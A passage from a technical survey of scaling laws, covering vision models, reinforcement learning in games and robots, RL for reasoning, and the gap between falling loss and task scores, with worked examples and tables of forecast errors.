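| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

Scores on the eye disease task could still improve, despite the flat line. Varying the colours and shapes of the training images raised the score by up to 3 points. With more data and larger images as well, a 50-layer network did slightly better than a 152-layer one. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found consistent gains on 12 other datasets, all collected from the web like ImageNet, so the source of the images may explain the difference.

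Fang's evidence is mainly about better network designs. Most of the models were trained only on ImageNet, and the slopes cover only a 13-point range of accuracy, so they are weak evidence about the effect of training on billions of more varied pictures.

### Scaling without labels

Self-supervised models learn from pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. *DINOv3* (2025) notes that instability had held back earlier attempts to scale this method. It describes models and datasets about ten times larger and reports that results also depend on how developers select the pictures.

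Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, compared self-supervised training with CLIP on the same 2 billion images. They trained vision networks with 1 to 7 billion parameters, connected each to the same language model, and tested each combination on 16 sets of questions about images. The average score of the self-supervised models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, while CLIP's mostly levelled off after 3 billion parameters. A sevenfold range of sizes is too narrow to establish the shape of the curve. All sizes also used the same training recipe, which may have suited the largest CLIP models poorly.

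The gains again depended on the data and the test. Self-supervised models trained only on ImageNet did not improve with size. With longer training, the 7-billion-parameter model kept improving on questions about text and charts up to 8 billion image views, but it stopped improving on questions about visual detail after 2 billion. Gains on older tests, such as ImageNet classification, were modest.

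*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) tests forecasts for a related method, in which a network learns to match the output of another version of itself. A law based on compute alone, fitted to small runs, missed the accuracy of larger runs by about 4 percentage points on ImageNet but only 0.3 on Maxar's satellite images. Accuracy on the satellite images changed little, which may have made it easier to forecast. A formula that accounted for limited data hardly improved the ImageNet forecast.

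### Simple visual tasks that models fail

Models that can answer difficult questions about pictures still fail visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) contains 85 problems, such as counting separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved 9 (11%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (4%), while three people averaged 96%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a newer test of seven kinds of easy visual task, also reports consistent weaknesses in models.

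Most of these failures seem to come from how models read the image rather than from faulty logic. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and attributes 53% to misreading what was visible, such as size or direction, 41% to missing something the picture only implied, and 5% to abstract reasoning. *BabyVision* (2026) suggests that models lose fine detail when they convert shapes into something closer to a verbal description. If so, a larger language model might not help much, because the detail would be lost before reasoning began.

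*KidVis* (2026) reports that adding parameters did not produce "linear improvements" on ten kinds of child-level visual task, and calls this a scaling paradox. But a power law doesn't predict linear improvement. To find out whether scale helps, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data and plot their errors on these tasks.

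## Learning by trial and error: games, robots and reasoning

The speech, translation and image systems described so far learned from data that people had collected before training. In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, produces its own data by acting. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat choices that led to a reward, so its behavior changes and it encounters new situations. Because the data keeps changing, there is less reason to expect a smooth learning curve.

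### Board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, looked for such a curve in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns entirely from games against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero uses the network to search possible continuations and finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training on those games improves the network, which improves the next round of searches.

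Jones varied the size of the network, the length of training and the size of the Hex board (from 3×3 to 9×9), then had the saved agents play about 700 million matches to calculate their Elo ratings. Because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, Jones knew the highest possible rating, whereas language researchers have to infer the lowest possible loss from a fitted curve.

On each board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. The resemblance is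 only rough, because a tenfold advantage wins that contest 91% of the time, while the corresponding 500-point lead should win about 95% of games.

Perfect play in Hex needed seven times as much compute for each step up in board size, or nearly 120,000 times as much on the 9×9 board as on the 3×3. Curves fitted to the smaller boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards to the fit. Low-compute experiments on easy Hex problems are therefore enough to estimate how much compute a hard one needs. Most scaling laws can't be used this way because they describe a single task. But few other fields have a measure of difficulty as simple as board size.

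An agent can also use compute to search during play. Jones found that ten times as much training could reduce the search needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, so an agent that examined 300 positions per move would need to examine only about 20.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same pattern when AlphaZero learned Connect Four and Pentago. Elo rose with the logarithm of compute, at similar rates in the two games. But all three games are small and have exact rules, and both players can see the whole board.

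### Scores that rise unevenly

Winning is a natural measure of progress in a two-player game, but many tasks only give the agent a score. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses the video game StarPilot as an example. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only a little more to average 15 or 20. A small improvement in skill can therefore raise the score sharply, which makes the curve of score against compute uneven.

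Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance: the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family can reach that score. Suppose the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 2 units of compute. Any agent that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 2, even if its own training took 5 units. Measured this way, performance followed a formula much like Kaplan's for language:

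I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^p + (E₀/E)^q

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, and E is the number of steps the agent has taken in the game. N₀, E₀, p and q are fitted constants, and 1/β = 1/p + 1/q. If p and q are both 1, β is one half. In that case, starting from the best balance between N and E, multiplying both by 10 multiplies I by 100, the same factor by which compute grows. Multiplying N alone by 10 multiplies I by only 3.3.

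The best agent at each budget follows a power law by definition, because its intrinsic performance equals its compute, so its fit isn't evidence of predictability. The evidence is that the same formula also fitted the learning curves of agents that were too large or too small for their budget. It did so in StarPilot, two other simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a digit-labelling task, once the researchers left out the start of training. A serious limit of the measure is that it can't forecast a score no agent has reached, because nobody knows how much compute that score requires.

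CoinRun, another of the games, needs no such conversion because the agent either collects a coin or fails. Increasing compute tenfold cut the number of failures per success by about 60% in the easy version and 67% in the hard one.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, returned to StarPilot and added Craftax, a harder game with enemies and dungeons. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels alone. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level, and these wins determined each agent's Elo rating. A win by one point counts as much as a win by twenty, so uneven scoring matters much less.

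The researchers fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute for runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then trained larger agents.

| Game | Training compute | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | 6% too high |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11% too high |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6% too low |
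| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11% too high |

Forecasts of the average score were much worse in both games. But even the Elo line may be starting to fail in Craftax. Among agents of the recommended size, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 120 Elo points, while the line predicts 224. A developer also can't tell from an Elo forecast of 2,267 how many points the agent will score in the game or which skills it will have.

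Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. Hilton and colleagues had reported exponents from 0.40 to 0.80, but they took results from partway through longer runs, as Kaplan's group had. Hilton's group suggested that careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every field, and Zheng's figures are fairly close to that.

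In Craftax, the best network size briefly fell as compute increased. A larger network did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then gave it up as they learned to enter the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another requires no extra capacity, so the smaller network had the advantage because it saw more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law can cover every task of this kind.

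### Robots

A physical robot can't practice on the scale of 700 million matches, because it acts in real time, someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt, and a bad movement can break equipment or hurt people. Many studies of scaling in robotics therefore use imitation learning, in which the robot learns from human demonstrations. Their curves show the gains from adding demonstrations rather than from more trial and error.

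*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, studies the number of demonstrations separately from the variety of places and objects in them. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Robots then made more than 15,000 attempts, all in places or with objects that were not in the training data. Testers scored each step and chose at random which system to run next, to reduce the risk of favouring one.

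The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number of environments, objects, and environment-object pairs. More demonstrations of the same pairs soon stopped helping, much as the speech models gained little from more audio of the same kind. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400, 800 and 1,600 in total. A developer who counted only demonstrations would conclude too early that more data had no value.

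With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each, robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts at four tasks in new places with new objects. Four people collected the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon. Each task had its own trained system, so the results don't show how much data a robot would need to learn a new task.

Each power law is fitted to six points, too few to estimate an error floor. For the mouse task, the researchers calculated that 1,191 pairs would raise the score to 0.99, but they did not test this forecast. If the error floor were even 1%, no number of pairs would be enough to reach that score.

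Enlarging the system's vision network raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the network that chooses movements brought no consistent gain, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 as it grew.

### Larger robot datasets

More recent projects use thousands of hours of recordings. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project by NVIDIA and two universities, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, then trained each model further on a small number of robot demonstrations. With more video, average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is complete success. The models' error at predicting human hand movements fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video (R² = 0.998).

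The published formula for that line is L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D), with D in hours. This gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, but a squared error can't be negative, so D presumably counts thousands of hours instead. Even then, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten before that. The researchers make no forecast beyond their data.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots on tasks unlike those in training, without further demonstrations. One robot's success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. A power law fitted to the first three failure rates predicts only about 33% success at 30,000 hours. The larger actual gain may not come from data alone, because the models also differed in training compute.

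*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks rose as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three types of robot. The paper calls this a scaling law, but it shows a rising trend without a formula that could be tested on a larger run.

The success rates in all three projects are developers' claims, based on their own tests. The projects also used different robots and tasks, and NVIDIA's group ran only about 20 trials per task for each method in its main tests. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that robotics research has mostly measured breadth, or success in new places and with new objects. A robot can improve in breadth and still be too imprecise for delicate work.

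Researchers can forecast a robot model's prediction error more easily than its success at tasks, because they can measure the error on recordings. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports close forecasts of prediction error for a model of fixed size with limited data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studied networks that predict an internal representation of what a robot will see next. It found that an ordinary power law's forecasts for larger runs had two to three times the error of forecasts from a formula whose exponent changes with compute. That formula also outperformed Caballero's.

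### Reasoning with checkable answers

Language models can practise much faster than robots if a program can check their answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, writing out its reasoning before the answer. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. If four of the 16 are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one 0.5 below. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those differences. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

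The study took more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of attempts with a right answer, on 1,000 problems that they kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For example, with R₀ at 30%, A at 60%, C_mid at 5,000 processor hours and B at 1, the model reaches 45% after 5,000 hours, 52.5% after 15,000 and 57% after 45,000. Far beyond C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, so the sigmoid differs from the earlier formulas mainly at low compute.

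That early part of the curve matters for forecasting. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training of a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000 hours. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the researchers left out more of the early results. Based on three repeated runs of a shorter experiment, the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 2 percentage points.

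This is a real forecast, but it extends only to twice the compute, and it predicts how the same run would continue rather than how a new and larger one would perform. The learning rate stayed constant after a brief warm-up, so results from partway through were what a shorter run would have given. This avoided the problem that misled Kaplan's group. For a larger model, the researchers extended the curve further, from 16,000 hours to 45,000, and it again stayed close to the results.

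The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed early progress but led to higher final scores, so a developer who compared methods after a short run could choose the wrong one. Some methods never produced a usable curve. The researchers' starting method became unstable after about 3,500 hours. The accurate forecasts apply only to methods that remained stable.

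Forecasts for other subjects are less settled. Khatri and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics and programming together, and both pass rates followed their predicted curves. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found less consistent results. It tested both the sigmoid and a straight line against logarithmic compute, and forecasts to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning. Both formulas fitted the earlier results with an average R² above 0.99, so a close fit did not show whether a forecast would be reliable.

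In chess experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the level a model can reach through reinforcement learning depends partly on the pretrained model it starts from, and that the amount of pretraining data affects how fast it learns. A curve fitted to one starting model may therefore not hold for another.

### Cost, safety and checking

With a fixed dataset, training compute accounts for most of the cost of a larger experiment, but an agent must also gather experience, which adds to the cost. Hilton and colleagues express the cost of each step in a game as the size of a network that would cost the same to run. If a game step costs as much as running a network with 100,000 parameters, shrinking the agent from 100,000 parameters to 10,000 cuts the total cost per step by only 45%. Training an agent that is much cheaper to run than its environment is therefore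 usually wasteful.

Delayed rewards increase the amount of experience an agent needs, because it has to work out which of many earlier actions earned the reward. Hilton and colleagues simulated longer delays in the digit-labelling task by crediting each action with rewards from further ahead. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to how far ahead the rewards were counted. The team also estimated that even an infinitely large network would need 18 million steps to average about 20 points in StarPilot, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person would, although people already know how to recognise objects.

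An agent learning by trial and error has to make mistakes, which do almost no harm in Hex but can be dangerous with a robot or a self-driving car. Developers can train the agent in a simulator, but the resulting curve then shows performance in the simulator. It may not hold in the real world if friction, lighting or human behavior is different there.

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell success from failure. A Hex game has a clear winner under the rules, and software can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests. The EgoScale researchers needed a scoring guide, with points for each sleeve, to judge shirt folding, and nobody has an exact test for a good essay. A reliable check measures success only on the problems it is applied to. In some of Khatri's small-batch runs, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate mathematics tests had stopped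 improving.

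## When lower loss does not mean a better task score

A developer who can forecast a language model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. The usual argument from one to the other has three premises:

- Loss falls predictably as compute and data grow.
- The task score is a stable function of the loss, so two models with the same loss get about the same score.
- The task is enough like the training data that a model which predicts the data better also does the task better.

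The evidence that loss is predictable is fairly good, at least for moderate extrapolations with a fixed method and fixed data. The other two premises fail more often. Even if all three hold, a task score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly while loss falls smoothly.

### How a steady gain can look sudden

Suppose a task takes ten steps, any wrong step ruins the result, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, the task succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 0.9 per step, the task succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 0.95, about 60%. The table shows a model whose error per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

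| Compute | Error per step | Ten-step tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10× | 20% | 11% |
| 100× | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000× | 5% | 60% |
| 10,000× | 2.5% | 78% |

The error per step follows a perfect power law. But someone who tried the smallest model on 100 such tasks would probably see it fail all of them, and might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. If the task had 50 steps, the model would need 100 times as much compute to reach a success rate of even 0.5%.

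The jump disappears when we score the share of correct steps, which rises from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. A user who needs all ten steps still sees the model go from almost useless to fairly reliable. The score per step is a better basis for a forecast because it already improves while the score for completing all ten steps is close to zero.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which language models did no better than chance below a certain size but did well above it. They called these abilities emergent and argued that they were hard to predict from the results of small models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps in performance came from the choice of score.

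The two claims are partly compatible. When small models' scores stay flat, those scores can't be used to forecast later gains, but they don't show that anything inside the model changes abruptly. If a different score rises smoothly, the models were improving all along. To forecast the original score, a developer must also know how the two scores are related, as in the ten-step example.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found support for the smooth view in multiple-choice tests. They measured each model's loss on the right answer instead of counting right answers, and that loss fell smoothly as training loss fell.

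A jump can also appear when a chart includes too few models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that with only five models across many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a break. They plotted dozens of models on tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and found smooth S-shaped curves.

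Neither explanation covers every case. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the score carefully removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in task results. Du and colleagues (2024) proposed that some abilities appear only when a model's loss drops below a threshold. A developer could use such a threshold to forecast when scores will start to rise, but would first have to find it by training some models whose loss falls below it.

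### Equal loss, unequal scores

Several groups have found that models with the same loss tend to get the same task score, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. As in the experiments by Mayilvahanan's group, this depends on the models having the same training data.

Models from different developers rarely have the same training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, drawn from six families. It ranked the models by loss on ordinary web text and by score on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.36, so loss was a poor guide to which model would do best.

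Patel's group did much better by running expert solutions, written by strong language models, through each candidate model. At every token they recorded measures such as whether the expert's next token was among the candidate's top five guesses. A combination of 80 such measures gave an average correlation of 0.81 on tests left out of the fit. The comparison with loss slightly favors the combination, because the researchers had fitted it to many of the same models' scores on the other tests. The best single measure, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54.

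The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting the same task scores against loss measured on different texts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, both groups followed the same curve with loss measured on C4. With loss measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better with loss measured on C4, but C4 looked better with loss measured on code.

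Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, also weakens the link between pretraining loss and task scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before post-training with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The gap was small on a test of broad knowledge but large on mathematics and following instructions. Before post-training, models with more compute quite often scored lower than models with less. Pretraining loss is fixed before post-training begins, so it can't by itself show how much a particular post-training method will improve scores.

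### Tasks unlike the training data

A developer can't assume that a general model improves on every kind of text at once. Brandfonbrener and colleagues related each model's training loss to its loss on other data with a power law much like the one they used to compare datasets. For models trained on English with little or no code, the exponent κ for loss on code was above 1, so equal reductions in training loss reduced loss on code by less and less. If κ were 2, for example, reducing the reducible training loss from 1.0 to 0.9 would reduce loss on code about six times as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. Even at their lowest possible training loss, these models would have a much higher loss on code than training on code could achieve.

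On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1, so later reductions in training loss helped more than earlier ones. Brandfonbrener's group suspects that these questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn.

Some abilities do not appear without the right data. In the Apple study *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and scores on mathematics and programming rose predictably with compute. When they trained models the same way on only C4, a dataset of web text, scores on general questions still improved, but scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance.

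### Translations that get worse

In these examples, loss on the task itself might still have been a reliable guide. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found cases where it was not, in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter encoder-decoder network on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or a mixture of English and one of the others. They did not repeat any text. At intervals they took a copy of the network, fine-tuned it on human translations, and measured its BLEU score and cross-entropy loss on the translation task.

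When the pretraining text included both languages of the pair, more pretraining improved both measures. Loss followed a power law with a floor, and BLEU followed a different curve:

BLEU = (log(A·D^α))^β

D is the amount of pretraining text, and A, α and β are fitted constants. Both laws, fitted to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining, matched later checkpoints well.

The results were different for English-to-French translation when models were pretrained only on English and then trained on a small set of translations (42 million or 210 million of the 21 billion available tokens). BLEU followed the curve at first, but past a certain amount of pretraining it fluctuated and sometimes fell, while the translation loss kept improving. A developer who looked only at the loss would have continued pretraining even when it made the translations worse.

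COMET scores showed the same pattern, so it wasn't specific to BLEU. One possible reason is that the model predicts each word of the reference from the correct words before it when researchers measure loss, but has to continue from its own words when it translates. An early mistake in a translation can therefore affect the rest of the sentence.

The mismatch in languages does not fully explain the result either. English-to-French BLEU scores followed the fitted curve after French-only pretraining but not after German-only or Romanian-only pretraining. But English-to-German scores followed their curve even when the pretraining text was entirely French or Romanian. Isik and colleagues suggest treating a poor fit as a warning that the pretraining data probably doesn't suit the task. They also found that pretraining hardly mattered when they fine-tuned on a large enough set of translations.

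### Larger models that do worse

McKenzie and colleagues (2023) studied tasks on which larger language models scored lower than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Loss keeps falling as the models grow, so measuring it does not reveal the problem.

Suppose a test requires a model to repeat a misquoted proverb exactly. A small model copies the misquote and passes. A larger model has learned the real proverb and writes that instead, which fails the test even though it would usually be the right prediction in ordinary text. A still larger model might follow the instruction despite having learned the proverb, and scores would rise again. A forecast based on the first two models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

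Wei and colleagues (2023) reported cases of this U-shaped pattern, in which scores fall with size and then rise again. A trend across small models, whether inverse scaling or steady improvement, is therefore weak evidence of how well much larger models will do.

### How many tasks follow a simple law

To find out how common such irregularities are, Lourie and colleagues went back to results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 language tasks. They checked whether the score on each task followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss:

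score = a·exp(c × loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely fitted the scaling trend. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

The study measured how well a curve fitted, not how far a forecast missed, so its results don't show that forecasts fail on 61% of tasks. Some of the sudden rises fitted an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, Gadre and colleagues claimed a predictable relation only for averages over carefully selected tasks. An average can rise smoothly while scores on individual tasks rise and fall, because their irregularities partly cancel out.

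The share also depends on how researchers run the tests. Lourie's group compared Gadre's results with those from DataDecide, another collection of models, on ten tasks that both had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. One difference was that Gadre's version had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's results showed an improvement, but DataDecide's showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Developers therefore have to check how loss relates to score on the exact test and kind of model they want to forecast.

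### Forecasting one score from others

Ruan and colleagues found a way to forecast task scores without training any models. They used existing results from 77 public models in 21 families, each a series of models of different sizes from one developer. One developer may need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same ability, so they measured each model's progress by its scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming rather than by compute.

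The method first condenses each model's standard benchmark scores into three numbers, each a weighted combination of those scores. Using only the weaker models, it then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the three numbers to the score on a harder task. Finally, it uses the curve to predict the stronger models' scores on that task. Within a model family, the main number rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), so a developer can also express the result as a compute requirement.

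Ruan's group fitted most of the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested them on 30 models with more. On the tasks that Wei's group had called emergent, the curves gave much more accurate forecasts than compute alone. In some cases they correctly predicted where scores would rise rapidly, even when fitted to models that scored only slightly above chance.

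Since this test was retrospective, the researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. The researchers also used weaker models to forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent on tasks that take many rounds of action, but they had only one or two models per benchmark to test those forecasts on.

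The method forecasts a model's score on a harder task from its scores on standard tasks. If the model has not been trained yet, a developer must first forecast those standard scores from compute, which adds error. The results show that scores on many tasks move together in a regular way, but they do not show that compute alone determines those scores.

### How large the errors are

More recent studies have tested forecasts of individual task scores and reported how far they missed. Krajewski and colleagues skipped loss entirely and related score directly to compute:

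−ln(score) = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are fitted for each test. For multiple-choice tests, the paper first rescales the score so that random guessing counts as zero. It gives no mechanism for the formula, but the ten-step task suggests one. Once the error per step is small in that task, −ln(score) is close to ten times that error, so it roughly halves, as the error does, with each tenfold increase in compute.

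They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP on about 20 tokens per parameter, then used it to forecast the scores of larger models on 12 tests.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested the link between loss and score on its own. They used a standard S-shaped law to predict the score from the model's actual loss later in training, so any error had to come from converting loss into a score. They compared this law with a small neural network, trained on about 9,500 earlier accuracy curves, that forecast the rest of a run from its first 20%.

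Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of one training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They then forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. The table shows each method's average error.

| Study | Basis of the forecast | Range | Tests | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7× | 12 | 2.0 |
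| Hu and colleagues | Actual later loss | Last 80% of a run | 66 | 3.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Early scores and loss on each word | Last 80% of a run | 66 | 2.0 |
| Patel and colleagues | Compute | 18× | 10 | 5.5 |
| Patel and colleagues | Loss on web text | 18× | 10 | 5.9 |
| Patel and colleagues | Predictions on expert solutions | 18× | 10 | 2.4 |

The rows from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differ. An average error of a few points can also be little better than a simple guess. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Hu's S-shaped law was off by 3.6 points even when given the actual loss, while always predicting the average score of earlier models would have been off by 3.9.

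The neural network had an advantage over the S-shaped law because it was given the model's early scores on the task. Those scores seem to have been very informative, since a version of the network that was given no losses still beat the S-shaped law on nine of ten standard tests. The S-shaped law's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models, so a relation fitted to one developer's models may not work for another's.

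Forecast errors vary widely between tests, which averages do not show. Krajewski's formula missed by 0.5 points on a set of science questions but by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Patel's experiment, all the curves for HellaSwag had an R² above 0.9 over the fitted steps, but the forecast from loss missed by 9.4 points and the forecast from expert solutions by 0.3. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the forecast from expert solutions missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right.

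Forecasting loss first and then converting it into a score can also compound errors. Suppose a loss forecast is off by 0.02, and the score is on a steep part of its curve, where each 0.01 of loss changes the score by two points. The forecast score is then off by four points even if the conversion is perfect. In a separate comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, forecasting the score through loss gave more than three times the relative error of forecasting it directly from compute.

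Their direct formula also has limits. The researchers left out scores less than five points above guessing because those were too noisy, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by test. The formula therefore works best after an ability has begun to appear. A formula with one bend, of the kind Caballero's group proposed, did better on six of the 12 tests but slightly worse on average. OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4, predicting its success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, though larger models did not always do better on individual problems.

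Zhang and colleagues forecast a range of attainable scores instead of one model's score. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models would exceed. With 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on hard mathematics problems. They fitted the curve relating this score to compute using models from one period, then checked it on models from the following three months, within the same range of compute.

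On four of six tests, the share of newer models above the line was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On hard mathematics, newer models scored above the line more often, and the attainable score at the same pretraining compute kept rising from one period to the next.

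## Separating compute from better methods in each field's record

When the attainable score rises at the same pretraining compute, as Zhang and colleagues found for hard mathematics, the cause must be better methods or better data. A field's published record includes these improvements, because a team that reports a new best result has usually improved the method as well as trained a bigger model. Controlled experiments exclude them by keeping the method fixed and varying only the compute or the data.

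Suppose that in some field ten times the compute cuts error by 20%, and better methods cut it by a further 10% each year. Over four years, the record-setting teams increase their compute a hundredfold. The added compute multiplies the error by 0.64 and better methods multiply it by 0.66, so the error falls to 42% of its starting value. Someone who plots the records against compute alone will conclude that each tenfold increase in compute cuts error by 35%, when the true figure is 20%.

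Adding the year to the fit helps only if the data include some recent models trained with little compute or some older ones trained with a lot. If every team's compute had grown at exactly the same rate, no statistical method could separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

A field's record includes the effects of both new methods and larger compute budgets, so it doesn't show how far error would have fallen if budgets had stayed the same. Controlled experiments can measure the effect of compute on one method, but they can't include methods that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can also rerun old work with new methods. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 handwritten-digit recognition network with later techniques and cut its error rate by 60%.

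### Two early surveys

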